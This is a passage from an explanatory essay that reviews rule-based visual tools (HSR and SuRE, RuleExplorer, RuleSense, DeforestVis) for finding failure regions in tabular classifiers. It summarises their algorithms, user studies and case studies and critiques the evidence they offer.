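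Moving up the hierarchy from a rule always leads to a broader group. There is normally nothing below the rule, because HSR stopped there during the walk and set cover then removed narrower rules for the same cases. The hierarchy therefore works well for an analyst who has found a bad rule and wants to know whether the problem extends to a larger group. It is less useful for checking whether a broad rule with an average error rate contains a smaller group that is much worse.

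### Tests on ten data sets

Yuan and colleagues tested HSR on ten data sets, varying the limits and measuring how many cases the rules covered, the number and length of the rules, and the algorithm's running time.

Coverage drops as the minimum fidelity approaches 90%. For a given forest, raising this limit can never make the candidate rules cover more cases. Any node that passes a strict limit also passes a lenient one, so with the lenient limit HSR would already have kept that node or a broader one above it. Rules also tend to be longer under a strict limit, because HSR has to go further down the tree before the model's predictions are uniform enough.

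Raising the minimum coverage removes narrow candidates without replacing them, because every node further down covers even fewer cases. Allowing more conditions lets HSR continue down branches it would otherwise abandon. In the walk above, a rule with a fourth condition might have covered some of the 200 applicants with low savings. The number of bins changes the forest itself, so its effect on coverage is harder to predict.

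The cases left uncovered at high fidelity are mainly those for which HSR can't find a large, simply described group with nearly uniform predictions. Ming and colleagues' diabetes model did badly on such patients, who remained after the rules had accounted for the clear predictions. If the same holds for another model, a stricter fidelity limit gives the analyst more accurate rules but hides some of the model's worst errors. The analyst can check for this without changing the algorithm by treating the uncovered cases as a group and calculating its error rate.

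According to the published version of the paper's abstract, HSR's run time "scales reasonably well". The forest depends on the bins and the model's predictions but not on the three limits, so a program can train it once and repeat only the walk and the set cover when the analyst changes a limit. Trying several settings therefore takes fairly little computation, and it seems wise because the limits greatly affect what the analyst sees.

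Yuan and colleagues also compared HSR with a single surrogate tree, using a minimum fidelity of 85% and three bins. HSR's rules were shorter and covered more cases, but there were more of them.

Using 100 trees instead of one leaves fewer cases without a rule, because a case can get a rule from any tree where a node on its path meets the limits. The rules are also shorter, because set cover tends to select rules that describe many cases, and these tend to have few conditions. The drawback is a larger number of rules, because rules from different trees overlap.

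It is less clear whether this makes HSR easier to read, because thirty rules with two conditions each contain as many conditions as twenty rules with three. An analyst who will read only twenty rules would want to know how many cases HSR's first twenty cover, compared with the tree's twenty largest.

In the preprint's abstract, Yuan and colleagues claimed that HSR outperforms surrogate decision trees. In the abstract of the 2024 version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics*, they claimed that HSR overcomes the shortcomings of such trees. They also specified there that they focus on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a feature. The more modest wording fits the results better, since HSR needs more rules and so isn't better in every respect.

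### Overlapping rules and unseen cases

The tests measure the rule set's coverage and size, but not how often the set as a whole gives the same prediction as the model on held-out data. Each rule met the minimum fidelity on the 80% of the data that HSR used to generate the rules.

This favours rules that happen to match the model better in the sample than they do overall, especially narrow rules. Suppose a rule matches the model on 80% of all applicants who satisfy its conditions, so it should fail an 85% limit. If the sample contains only 50 such applicants, the rule still has a 19% chance of passing. With 500 applicants, the chance is well under 1%. The trees make the problem worse, because they search for splits that produce uniform predictions and will sometimes find uniformity that exists only in the sample. The analyst can easily correct for this by running the model on new unlabelled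 cases and counting again.

Overlapping rules in the set may contradict each other, and the preprint gives no procedure for deciding between them. The SuRE interface displays the overlap but does not resolve any contradiction. Andrienko and colleagues list SuRE among the systems that rarely address contradictions between rules. Their own tool, RuleSense, searches for such contradictions explicitly.

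The minimum fidelity limits how many cases two contradictory rules can share, because at least one of them disagrees with the model on every shared case. With a minimum of 85%, each rule can disagree with the model on at most 15% of its cases. A rule that covers 200 applicants and one that covers 100 can therefore contradict each other on at most 45 applicants (30 plus 15), which is still nearly half of the smaller group.

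A contradiction between rules may help an analyst, who can look up what the model predicted in cases where two of its general tendencies conflict. But calculating the set's fidelity requires a single prediction per case. That prediction could come, for example, from the most faithful matching rule or from a vote among all matching rules. Ranking the rules by fidelity would settle every conflict but would turn the set into a rule list.

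Cases that no rule covers also need a prediction. Suppose a rule set covers 85% of the data and matches the model on 90% of those cases. If it predicts the more common class for the rest, and this matches the model 55% of the time, its overall fidelity is about 85%. Handling the uncovered cases differently would change this figure, even with the same rules. In a later comparison in *RuleExplorer*, HSR's fidelity on held-out data ranged from 57% to 93%, depending on the data set and the model, with every method limited to 80 rules.

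## SuRE: what analysts did with the rule hierarchy

HSR builds its hierarchy without true labels. SuRE, the interface that displays the rules, can use true labels to count the model's errors in any group that the rules describe. According to the code page for *SuRE*, the analyst prepares and uploads a file with each case's features, its true label and the model's prediction, then sets the limits for the rules and generates them.

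SuRE needs the model's predictions but not the model itself, so the analyst chooses which cases to examine. A search for failures should use held-out data.

### The feature-aligned tree

The main view is a feature-aligned tree. Each column belongs to one feature and each row to one level of depth. A rule with three conditions runs down three rows, and each condition sits in the column of the feature it tests. The four illustrative loan rules from the discussion of HSR would take up these cells (the second level has two lines here to keep the branches apart):

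| | Earlier default | Income | Employment | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First condition | yes | low | | |
| Second condition, under "earlier default" | | low: predict default | short: predict default | |
| Second condition, under "low income" | | | short: predict default | high: predict repayment |

The two nodes for short employment share a column, so a reader can look down that column to find both and see how the model treats these people. In an ordinary tree drawing, the nodes could be far apart. The shared column partly makes up for a weakness of the hierarchy, which spreads a condition over several branches whenever it isn't the first one in a rule.

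RuleMatrix also gives each feature a column, but each of its rows is a whole rule. In *DeforestVis*, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2024) criticise both RuleMatrix and the 2019 surrogate tree for using flat tables that disregard the hierarchy of the rules. SuRE keeps the columns and the hierarchy, but this leaves a lot of empty space, and Andrienko and colleagues describe the result as a sparse matrix.

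Each node represents the cases that meet its condition and all the conditions above it. Its size shows how many cases it covers, its colour shows the class label, and its shading marks the model's errors. To find a failure region, an analyst therefore looks for a large, heavily shaded node.

The upper nodes of the tree can show errors in some groups with mixed predictions, although these groups could never become rules themselves. A finished rule has to meet the minimum fidelity, so the model gives nearly everyone in its group the same prediction. The broader groups above it don't have to meet that limit. The group "Earlier default" may contain both predicted defaults and predicted repayments, and it still gets a node with its own shading. The tree shows such a group only if at least one rule starts with the same conditions, and cases that no rule covers may have no node at all.

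SuRE also shows the rules as a plain text list and as a hierarchical list that groups rules that begin the same way. Analysts can filter the display to show only the rules relevant to a particular question. Another view shows the overlap between rules. Analysts need to check this before adding up errors from different branches, because the same applicant may be in several of them.

### Does lining up the features help?

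Two of SuRE's developers had already tested aligned columns. In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) recruited 338 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website that finds paid study participants. Everyone worked with the same 18 rules, which used eight features and had at most three conditions each. One group read the rules as ordinary text. The other three groups saw each feature in its own column, with the conditions shown as text, small graphics or both.

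Participants answered two kinds of multiple-choice question. In one, they started from conditions and identified a prediction, such as the most common prediction among the rules that match a person with high calcium. In the other, they started from a prediction and identified a condition, such as the most common magnesium value among the rules that predict high risk.

The rules were about diabetes, but Yuan and colleagues replaced names such as "age" and "BMI" with the names of minerals and invented an illness. They did this because people in a pilot had answered from what they already knew about diabetes and hardly looked at the display.

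With ordinary text, both kinds of question took around 40 seconds on average. The columns saved this much time:

| Layout | From conditions to predictions | From predictions to conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Text in columns | 18.4 seconds | 7.4 seconds |
| Graphics in columns | 19.4 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| Text and graphics in columns | 18.6 seconds | 9.9 seconds |

Accuracy was close to 100% on the first kind of question, and no layout changed it by more than three percentage points on either kind. Yuan and colleagues had expected little difference in accuracy because they designed the questions to measure speed. They had also expected text and graphics together to work best and the familiar plain text to inspire the most confidence, but neither happened.

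Yuan, Nov and Bertini explain the time saving in *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), a longer version of the paper. To answer the calcium question, a reader must first find the rules that mention calcium, then check which values they allow, then compare the predictions. Columns speed up the first step, and graphics help with the second, though their effect is smaller. Yuan and colleagues didn't test graphics without columns, so the results don't show how much graphics would help on their own.

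This large preregistered experiment is good evidence for columns, which cut answering time by nearly half. But it tested only flat, non-interactive lists and deliberately left out statistical information about the rules. Participants also saw no error marks, so they didn't have to look for a group on which the model did badly.

Answering the calcium question also means counting rules instead of people. Suppose three matching rules predict high risk and cover 40 people each, while a fourth predicts low risk and covers 600. The most common prediction among the rules is "high risk", even though the low-risk rule covers most of the people. SuRE's node sizes show this difference. Yuan and colleagues say they measured how well people understood the rules, and that more experiments would be needed to find out whether faster reading leads to a better understanding of the model.

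### Following a heavily shaded node

In this invented example, an analyst uses SuRE to search for a region where a loan model fails. The model made predictions for 2,000 applicants it wasn't trained on and got 300 (15%) wrong. One second-level node is heavily shaded. The analyst follows its path upwards and finds that it describes people with low savings and short employment.

| Group | Applicants | Model errors | Error rate |
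|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |
| Low savings (the parent) | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Low savings, short employment (the shaded node) | 150 | 54 | 36% |
| Low savings, earlier default (a sibling) | 160 | 24 | 15% |
| High income, short employment (another branch) | 120 | 42 | 35% |

The analyst first compares the node with its parent. The parent, whose only condition is low savings, has a slightly raised error rate of 20%. Without the 150 people in the shaded node, it has 46 errors among 350 applicants, or 13%, which is below the overall rate. The sibling's error rate is no worse than average either, so low savings don't seem to be the problem.

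The analyst next looks down the employment column and finds another heavily shaded node, for people with a high income and short employment. The two groups have quite different finances, but both have short employment and nearly the same error rate. The analyst then puts employment first in the hierarchy and gets a node for everyone with short employment. It contains 400 applicants and 140 errors, which is again 35%. The error rate for the other 1,600 applicants is 10%.

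The failure region in this example is therefore "short employment", which the original hierarchy had split up. An analyst who stopped at the first shaded node would have reported a group less than half as large and attributed the failures to short employment combined with low savings. To find the full region in a text list, the analyst would have had to notice that two rules in different places shared their second condition.

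Adding up the errors in the two shaded nodes wouldn't have given the right total, because someone with low savings and a high income could be in both. The overlap view would show this.

A node's size also matters, because a small node can have a high error rate by chance. A node with 20 applicants and seven errors would have an error rate of 35%, which looks about as bad as the others. But if the model's real error rate in such a group were an ordinary 15%, seven or more errors would still occur 2% of the time. A tree with 50 such nodes would contain about one false alarm on average. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the group of 150, since the 95% interval around its 36% error rate runs from roughly 28% to 44%.

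The analyst can also regenerate the rules with other settings. More bins, for example, might reveal that the errors are concentrated among people who started their job very recently. A lower minimum coverage could reveal narrower groups. If the same region keeps appearing, it at least doesn't depend on one particular setting.

However, the errors come from the same 2,000 applicants every time, and the analyst has picked the worst node out of dozens. To check the region, the analyst would write down its conditions, including the cut points, and count the errors among new labelled applicants who meet them. Uploading the new data to SuRE and generating rules again would be less reliable, because the percentile bins could shift and the region might not get a node.

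### Students could read it

Yuan and colleagues tested SuRE in two ways, one of which was a usability study. In it, 24 students used the feature-aligned tree to answer ten scored questions. Between 22 and 24 students (92% to 100%) answered each question correctly.

The tree uses position, size, colour and shading to convey information, and people evidently learn to read it even though the format is unfamiliar. As with the nine people who tried RuleMatrix, the scores are too close to the maximum to show much more. A student who correctly reads a node's error rate has done one step of the search above, but hasn't decided which node to look at or whether short employment explains the errors better than low savings.

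### What seven bank practitioners asked

The second study was closer to real work. Seven bank practitioners thought aloud while using SuRE to explore a model trained on loan data, in sessions of 90 to 120 minutes. Yuan and colleagues recorded 63 questions that came up and sorted 53 of them into seven types.

Nine questions per person is one every 10 to 13 minutes, if the analysts spent the whole session exploring. The questions in the layout study took well under a minute. An analyst's own questions evidently involve many small look-ups with a good deal of thought in between. Saving 18 seconds on each look-up may add up, but deciding what to look up next probably takes longer than the look-ups themselves.

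Only three questions were about what leads to the model's errors. Yuan and colleagues rate SuRE as partially supporting these questions, because its rules approximate the model's predictions rather than its errors.

That is a fair rating. SuRE can show which of its groups has the most errors, which was enough in the invented example. But answering "what leads to errors?" requires finding the conditions that best separate wrong predictions from correct ones, and HSR does not search for them. If the errors depend on a feature that the model ignores, the hierarchy may have no node for it, and an analyst could check every shaded node without finding the cause. The display gives no warning of this, so an analyst who sees errors spread fairly evenly over the tree may conclude that the model has no failure regions.

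I doubt that practitioners care little about errors, even though only three of the 63 questions were about them. That count understates the participants' interest, because some of their searches for particular rules were also searches for nodes with many errors. People also tend to ask a tool the questions it seems able to answer, and most of what SuRE displays is about predictions. A study of seven people is too small to show how often bank analysts in general look for errors.

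### Two conditions at a time

The practitioners rarely combined more than two conditions. As calculated earlier, eight features, three bins and up to three conditions give 7,740 possible groups, but only 740 of them use one or two conditions. Anyone who stops at two conditions overlooks more than 90% of the groups that HSR can choose from.

How much this matters depends on the model. In the RuleMatrix case study, the filters for age and glucose accounted for most of the fall in the diabetes network's accuracy, so someone who stopped after two features would have found most of the problem. But suppose two conditions describe a group of 300 loan applicants, and a third condition narrows it to 60. If a model is wrong about 60% of those 60 and 15% of the other 240, someone who stopped at two conditions would see an error rate of 24%, which looks only mildly worrying.

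Drawing on the SuRE study, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues limited the rules in their tool, DeforestVis, to a single condition each. They call these rules decision stumps. DeforestVis builds them with AdaBoost, a method that fits one stump after another, each time giving more weight to the cases that earlier stumps got wrong. Because the stumps form a surrogate, a stump is wrong when it disagrees with the model. The extra weight therefore goes to cases that are hard to imitate, which the model may or may not misclassify.

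The stumps then vote, and a more accurate stump has a greater say. If $\text{err}_m$ is the weighted share of cases that stump $m$ gets wrong, its vote has the weight

$$\alpha_m = \log\frac{1-\text{err}_m}{\text{err}_m}$$

A stump that is wrong 10% of the time has a weight of 2.2, compared with 0.4 for one that is wrong 40% of the time and zero for one that is wrong half the time.

Single conditions suit the way the practitioners worked and are easier to read, but the change makes failure regions harder to find. A single condition such as "income below 30,000" describes a very broad group, and a region defined by income and employment together would have no rule. SuRE's users habitually stopped at two conditions, but the hierarchy let them go one level deeper when a node looked suspicious.

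### Their own thresholds, their own knowledge

The practitioners also wanted to set their own thresholds. HSR's percentile cut points may mean nothing to a lender. If a bank treats applicants differently above a certain credit score, its analysts will want to compare applicants just above and just below that score.

DeforestVis lets users look at how the cases are distributed along a feature, override a rule's threshold and see how this affects the surrogate on a separate test set. Using separate data is a sensible precaution, because anyone who can move a threshold freely can also move it until a group looks as bad as possible. But the test set in DeforestVis checks the altered surrogate. An analyst who uses thresholds to search for the model's mistakes would need to check the resulting group's error rate on separate data too.

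Yuan and colleagues also observed that participants worked differently when they knew the domain. In the pilot for the layout study, prior knowledge let people answer questions about diabetes rules without properly reading them. This was a problem for an experiment on layouts, but such knowledge is useful in a bank, where someone who knows lending can tell at once that a rule makes no sense.

Andrienko and colleagues built RuleSense largely to let experts look for implausible or contradictory rules. It works without labelled data, whereas they describe tools like SuRE as strongly dependent on data. Four machine learning experts and an epidemiologist took part in the evaluation, and the epidemiologist compared the rules of a COVID-19 model with their own knowledge of the pandemic.

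Expert judgement can supplement labels in finding errors, but it can't replace them. The rule "low income and short employment, predict default" sounds reasonable, but the model may still be wrong about a third of the people the rule covers. An expert who judges rules by how sensible they sound would overlook this one, while SuRE's shading would draw attention to it. Conversely, a strange rule may describe a group in which the model is nearly always right.

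### No known fault to find

Yuan and colleagues did not plant a known fault in the loan model, so there is no way to know how many failure regions the seven practitioners missed. They could, for example, have trained the model on data with the wrong labels for self-employed applicants under 25, then counted how many practitioners noticed. Nobody checked the reported regions on held-out data either, so some may have been chance findings, like the node with seven errors among 20 applicants.

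These omissions are understandable in a study of how practitioners work, and the list of question types is a useful result. An experiment to measure error detection directly with SuRE would have to record separately whether the generated hierarchy contains a node for the planted fault and whether the analyst finds it. If seven practitioners failed to notice a fault among young self-employed applicants, they might have stopped reading after two conditions. Or set cover might have removed the only rule that mentioned self-employment, in which case no amount of training with the interface would have helped them.

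## RuleExplorer: a hierarchy that keeps the rare rules

RuleExplorer keeps all the rules, so none are lost to set cover. It displays at most 80 at a time, gives unusual rules priority, and lets the analyst open the rules most similar to any rule on the screen. Zhen Li, Yao Ming (who also worked on RuleMatrix) and their colleagues designed it with eight experts from banks and trading companies. *RuleExplorer* reports that one of them, a data scientist, expected unusual rules to cover a few problematic cases that deserve a closer look.

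### Rules from inside the model

RuleExplorer works on tree ensembles, meaning random forests, whose trees vote, and boosted-tree models, in which each new tree corrects the combined prediction of the earlier ones. It can read the rules from the model's trees, so it doesn't need to train a surrogate. The credit-card forest discussed below has 200 trees and 7,085 rules, or about 35 per tree.

A rule in RuleExplorer is only one small part of the model, whereas a rule in RuleMatrix or HSR describes what the whole model predicts for a group. An applicant follows one path in each of the 200 trees, so 200 rules contribute to every prediction. A single rule can therefore be wrong about everyone it covers but be outvoted by the other 199 trees every time.

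To study a neural network with RuleExplorer, an analyst first has to train a tree ensemble to imitate it. Suppose there are two classes, the ensemble matches the network on 95% of cases, and the 80 displayed rules match the ensemble on 90%. The rules then match the network on between 85% and 95% of cases.

### Scoring how odd a rule is

RuleExplorer turns each rule into a list of numbers, or vector. A condition on a numeric feature becomes its lower and upper limits, expressed as percentiles. If 60% of applicants are 40 or younger, "age at most 40" becomes (0, 0.6). A condition on a categorical feature becomes one number per category, which is the category's share of all cases if the rule allows it and 0 otherwise. If three categories contain 10, 20 and 30 cases and the rule allows only the first two, the numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 0.

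The program then fits a logistic regression, a standard formula that converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability for each class. The training examples are the rules themselves, and the regression learns to guess a rule's class from its conditions. If $p_j$ is the probability that it gives to the class that rule $j$ actually predicts, the rule's oddity is

$$s_j = 1 - p_j$$

Suppose nearly all rules that mention a low income and an earlier default predict rejection, but one predicts approval. If the regression gives approval a probability of 10% for that rule, the rule has what Li and colleagues call an anomaly score of 0.9.

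The score compares a rule only with the model's other rules and doesn't depend on true labels or on the number of cases the rule covers. It can therefore miss a mistake that many rules share. If hundreds of rules wrongly reject self-employed applicants, the regression learns this as the normal pattern and gives each of those rules a low score. But a sensible exception can score high, because the regression adds up the effects of separate conditions and can't represent something like "low income matters unless savings are high".

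### Choosing 80 rules

For the first screen, RuleExplorer looks for a small selection of rules that reproduces the model's predictions and includes odd rules where possible. Li and colleagues write this as

$$\min_{z_1,\dots,z_m} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\hat{y}_i, \ell_i) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j s_j \qquad \text{with } z_j \in \{0,1\}, \;\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \le M$$

The model has $m$ rules, and $z_j$ is 1 if the selection includes rule $j$ and 0 otherwise. $M$ is the maximum number of rules, which Li and colleagues set at 80 based on screen size and the experts' preferences. The left-hand sum runs over $n$ cases and penalises differences between the selected rules' class scores $\hat{y}_i$ and the full model's prediction $\ell_i$. The right-hand sum, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards oddity.

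The penalty for a single case is

$$L(\hat{y}_i, \ell_i) = \max\Big(\xi - \big(\hat{y}_{i,\ell_i} - \max_{c \neq \ell_i} \hat{y}_{i,c}\big),\; 0\Big)$$

To avoid a penalty, the selected rules must favour the model's class over every other class by at least $\xi$. If $\xi$ is 0.3 and the model approves an applicant, scores of 0.7 for approval and 0.3 for rejection incur no penalty. Scores of 0.55 and 0.45 incur a penalty of 0.2 because they differ by only 0.1, even though the selected rules still approve the applicant. Like the general surrogate formula, the penalty does not use the true label.

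Li and colleagues first set $\lambda$ to zero and choose the $\xi$ that gives the highest fidelity. They then raise $\lambda$ as long as fidelity falls by no more than 1%. Oddity therefore mainly affects the choice between selections that imitate the model about equally well. Finding the exact optimum would take too long, so the program lets each $z_j$ take fractional values, solves this easier problem and rounds the results. This still takes about a minute for the credit-card model and three to four hours for the stock model.

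### Opening up a neighbourhood

RuleExplorer assigns every hidden rule to the displayed rule with the most similar conditions, giving more weight to the features that many rules use. In the credit-card model, each displayed rule has about 88 hidden rules assigned to it on average. When the analyst chooses some displayed rules, the program pools them with their assigned hidden rules and runs its rule selection again on the cases that these rules cover. The chosen rules stay on the screen, with the new ones indented beneath them.

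The stock model has 81,000 rules, so one rule on the first screen has about 1,000 neighbours. Selecting one rule from that group would leave about a dozen if the neighbours were evenly spread. The analyst can reach any rule in a few steps, but has to know which rule to select at each step.

In the earlier ten-applicant example, set cover dropped r3, the rule that covered all of the model's errors. RuleExplorer would have kept r3 in its hierarchy, but could easily have left it hidden on the first screen. r3 predicted repayment, as r1 and r2 did, so it would probably have had a low oddity score unless its conditions were unusual.

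A branch in HSR is a subgroup defined by shared conditions, such as "earlier default", whereas a branch in RuleExplorer is a collection of similar rules that may cover different people and predict different classes. A RuleExplorer branch has no conditions of its own, so an analyst can't apply it to new data and count the errors in it. The analyst can do this only for single rules or for groups they define with the tool's filters.

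The rules appear in a matrix like RuleMatrix's, with columns for coverage, oddity and confidence. Confidence is the share of covered cases whose true label matches the rule's class, so it measures the rule's accuracy, not the model's. The credit-card display contains the 518 applicants used for training (75% of the data), so these accuracies are probably too high.

### Fidelity with 80 rules

Li and colleagues compared the fidelity of their selections with that of RuleMatrix and HSR on six public data sets. They trained a random forest and a boosted-tree model on 75% of each data set, limited every method to 80 rules, and measured fidelity on the other 25%. They averaged the results over five runs.

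| Data set | Classes | Model | RuleExplorer | RuleMatrix | HSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 2 | Forest | 95.4% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| | | Boosted | 92.5% | 90.8% | 86.8% |
| Wine quality | 2 | Forest | 87.3% | 86.7% | 74.8% |
| | | Boosted | 83.5% | 80.7% | 73.7% |
| Crime | 2 | Forest | 91.8% | 90.4% | 89.1% |
| | | Boosted | 91.2% | 89.9% | 83.7% |
| Abalone | 4 | Forest | 83.9% | 82.4% | 67.0% |
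| | | Boosted | 89.7% | 82.7% | 57.2% |
| Obesity | 7 | Forest | 85.6% | 77.2% | 72.8% |
| | | Boosted | 94.7% | 83.9% | 72.3% |
| Dry bean | 7 | Forest | 97.4% | 97.0% | 87.3% |
| | | Boosted | 91.5% | 91.5% | 83.7% |

HSR comes last in every row. It trails RuleExplorer by an average of 7 points on the data sets with two classes and 17 points on those with more than two, and does worst on abalone and obesity. RuleExplorer's lead over RuleMatrix is less than 3 points in nine of the twelve rows. Most of that lead comes from three models, all for data sets with more than two classes.

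Li and colleagues tested their own method and explain how they tuned it, but they don't say which limits they gave HSR. Yuan and colleagues designed HSR to keep rule sets small, so a quota of 80 rules better suits a method built around that number. HSR's fidelity also depends on how Li and colleagues handled cases that no rule covered and rules that contradicted each other, which they don't explain.

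RuleExplorer also picks its rules from the model itself, while RuleMatrix and HSR use only the model's inputs and outputs, but this difference alone doesn't explain the result. Li and colleagues tested node harvest, an older method that also selects rules from inside the model but can handle only two classes. Node harvest beat RuleMatrix on only one of six models and scored 51.8% on the wine forest.

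High fidelity matters to anyone who wants to understand the model from one screen of rules. But it doesn't show that the 80 rules include the faulty ones, and the comparison didn't test whether they do. The only evidence on faults comes from two case studies.

### Credit cards: mislabelled applicants and a driver's licence

A bank account manager and the data scientist mentioned above used RuleExplorer to examine a random forest that approves or rejects credit-card applications. The forest was right on 83.6% of 500 test cases.

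The manager started with the common rules and found most of them reasonable. One stood out because its confidence was much lower than other rules with similar coverage. It covered applicants who had earlier defaults, no job and no income but were labelled "approved". He used the filters and found that most other similar applicants were labelled "rejected". He changed the inconsistent labels to "rejected", and the accuracy rose to 86.2% after retraining.

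He then sorted the rules by oddity. The oddest one approved young, single, unemployed people with modest incomes. It covered just one applicant, an 18-year-old with ten years of work experience, and the manager changed the applicant's label to "rejected" too.

The next rule approved people with some debt, a low credit score and a driver's licence. Most of the people it covered also had a clean record and some income, and the bank had approved 98% of all applicants with both. The manager concluded that the licence had nothing to do with the approvals. The two experts found similar accidental associations behind 16 of the 20 oddest rules and wrong labels behind two. They corrected the labels and added generated applicants to the training data to break the associations, and accuracy rose to 88.6%.

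The test set makes these gains hard to interpret. Only about 172 of the 500 test cases were real applicants. The data scientist generated the rest with a program and labelled them together with the manager. The two experts changed the training data to fit their own judgement, then measured accuracy largely on cases they had labelled themselves. A higher score may mean that the forest's predictions matched their judgement more often, not necessarily that it predicted repayment better.

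The meaning of the features is also uncertain. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (Australian Credit Approval)*, all feature names and values in this file are meaningless symbols, to keep the data confidential. Names such as "prior default" and "driver's licence" must therefore come from somewhere else, and the suspicious applicant's 18 and 10 may not be an age and a number of working years. According to OpenML's *Australian Credit Approval*, someone also filled in the missing values in an unclear way, which could produce odd combinations too. The case shows how experts would work with the tool, but their corrections may have introduced mistakes into the data.

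### Stocks: a rule about banks

A junior trader examined a boosted-tree model that predicts whether a US stock will rise, fall or stay stable over the next seven days. The model was trained on 119,416 samples from April 2020 to April 2023 and correctly predicted 56.26% of 10,062 samples from May to August 2023.

The trader sorted the rules by the feature they used most, a price indicator. Low values normally led to a prediction of "stable", but one rule with a low value predicted "increase", and its conditions included "industry = bank". Banks had grown during the training period but not during the test period. He removed the industry feature, and accuracy on bank stocks rose from 48.9% to 51.2%.

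He then noticed that many "increase" rules relied on how much the price had varied over 60 days, which gives little information about its direction. He added new indicators and later removed nine features that seemed redundant. The final accuracy was 59.2%.

| Change | What drew attention to it | Extra correct test predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Credit: relabel inconsistent approvals | A common rule with low confidence | 13 of 500 |
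| Credit: correct labels and add applicants | The 20 oddest rules | 12 of 500 |
| Stocks: remove industry | One rule that differed from similar ones | about 26 of 10,062 |
| Stocks: add indicators | Heavy use of one feature | about 184 of 10,062 |
| Stocks: remove nine features | Features that seemed to add nothing | about 86 of 10,062 |

Even the final stock model may be weak. The first model was right on 26.7% of rising stocks, 41.5% of falling ones and 66.6% of stable ones. If these are shares of each true class, an overall accuracy of 56.26% means that between 59% and 74% of the test samples were stable. Always predicting "stable" would then have been right at least 59% of the time, and about 68% if rises and falls were equally common. The trader cared more about finding rising stocks than about overall accuracy, but adding the indicators only raised accuracy on rising stocks from 26.35%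 to 28.24%.

In a three-month simulation, buying the 20 stocks most likely to rise in each seven-day cycle earned an excess return of 48.7%. The trader had checked each change against the test data. If the simulation covered the same months as that data, the return doesn't show how the strategy would do in new months.

### Is an odd rule a wrong rule?

The driver's licence rule was odd, but its predictions were mostly right. The people it covered were good applicants whom the bank had approved, so their error rate would not have raised concern. The rule could do harm only later, if applicants with a licence and an earlier default met its conditions, and even then it would control only one vote in 200.

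In the credit-card case, the larger gain came from a common rule, not an odd one. The rule stood out because of its low confidence, which depends on true labels. An analyst using RuleMatrix's striped boxes or SuRE's shading could have found a group like this without an oddity score.

Looking for odd rules can reveal problems that error marks miss. The rule about the 18-year-old covered a single training case, and the tree had learned it from that case's label, so the rule was 100% accurate on the training data. If the label was wrong, counting errors on that data could not have revealed the mistake, but the rule still looked strange beside its neighbours. A small test set may also have no cases that match such a rare rule.

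The bank rule comes closest to identifying a failure region. The model was wrong about 51% of bank stocks, compared with 44% of all stocks, and the trader found that group through an unusual rule. But he found the rule by sorting on one feature, not by using the oddity score, and an error rate for each industry would have shown the same gap.

The experts found 18 faults in the 20 oddest rules, but they didn't examine 20 ordinary rules for comparison. A forest chooses its features partly at random, so many of its rules probably contain some condition that a banker would call irrelevant. If 15 of 20 ordinary rules also had accidental associations, the oddity score would have contributed little.

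The accuracy gains need a control as well. A net gain of 12 or 13 predictions could be due to chance if retraining changed many predictions in both directions. If it fixed 40 and broke 27, for example, the gain would not be statistically significant. Repeating the training several times, with and without the corrections, would have shown whether the corrections caused the gain.

In interviews, six of the experts who had advised on the design said they liked the tool. Three of them hadn't taken part in the case studies and needed only 5 to 15 minutes to learn it and carry out an analysis. Li and colleagues leave a comparison with RuleMatrix and similar tools to future work.

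### RuleSense: contradictory and implausible rules

Andrienko and colleagues built RuleSense to check rules against expert knowledge. It reports a contradiction when two rules predict different classes and one rule's conditions are strictly more general than the other's. For example, "if earlier default, predict default" contradicts "if earlier default and high savings, predict repayment", because everyone covered by the second rule also satisfies the first.

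This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning because it leaves out rules that overlap only partly, such as "earlier default, predict default" and "high savings, predict repayment". It also includes reasonable exceptions, since high savings may well outweigh an earlier default.

To help experts find implausible rules, RuleSense displays a grid for each class. The rows are features, the columns are ranges of values, and a darker cell means more rules use that range. An expert can see which features the model uses to recognise a class, then filter for rules that lack an essential feature or allow a strange value. The grid counts rules instead of cases, so a rule that affects only a few cases is as visible as one that affects thousands.

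Andrienko and colleagues applied RuleSense to a random forest that classifies the movements of fishing vessels as travelling forward, trawling, entering or leaving port, or anchoring. The forest has 100 trees and 9,939 distinct rules, and it classifies 99.33% of 4,798 test cases correctly. Removing 113 contradictory rules had no effect on accuracy. They also removed 311 rules that more general ones made redundant, and then 612 that made little sense to them, including 144 that recognised port movements without using the distance to a port. Accuracy was still 99.33% after they had removed about a tenth of the rules.

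Seven of the removed rules predicted trawling at speeds that are unusually high for it. They applied to only two to six cases, and most of their predictions were wrong. Removing them didn't change the accuracy either, presumably because the other trees had already outvoted them, so they don't seem to have caused any of the model's roughly 32 test errors. Such implausible rules might still matter for vessels unlike those in the test set, which is the main reason Andrienko and colleagues give for checking a model's logic.

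The second model predicts COVID-19 levels in 52 Spanish provinces and was right on 91.45% of 468 cases. The epidemiologist in the evaluation spent an hour and a half examining its rules with the developers' help. The rules relied on the level of infection in separate weeks and did not capture whether cases were rising or falling. The epidemiologist also noted that the data left out travel between regions, and suggested adding both kinds of information. No single odd rule would have revealed these gaps, because the information was missing from all the rules. Nobody retrained the model to see whether the changes would reduce its errors.

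The four machine learning experts assessed RuleSense from illustrated slides and answered questions about it, so their opinions are more about the idea than about using it. Two of them noted that contradictions are normal in a random forest. One also objected that RuleSense treats rules in isolation, although the forest combines them in a vote. Andrienko and colleagues accept that contradictions are signs of unstable or ambiguous regions rather than errors to delete, and they advise against removing rules without labelled data to check the effect.

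If contradictions mark unstable regions, the model's error rate should be higher on cases where contradictory rules apply. Andrienko and colleagues had the labels to test this on both models, but they only report accuracy after removing rules. The COVID-19 model would be the better one to test, since it made about 40 errors on a much smaller set of cases.

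## Rules fitted to the model's errors: error trees and Divisi

None of the tools described so far uses the model's errors to choose its rules, although some of them mark errors beside the rules afterwards. An analyst with labelled cases can bring the errors in earlier, by marking each case "model right" or "model wrong" and fitting rules to those marks:

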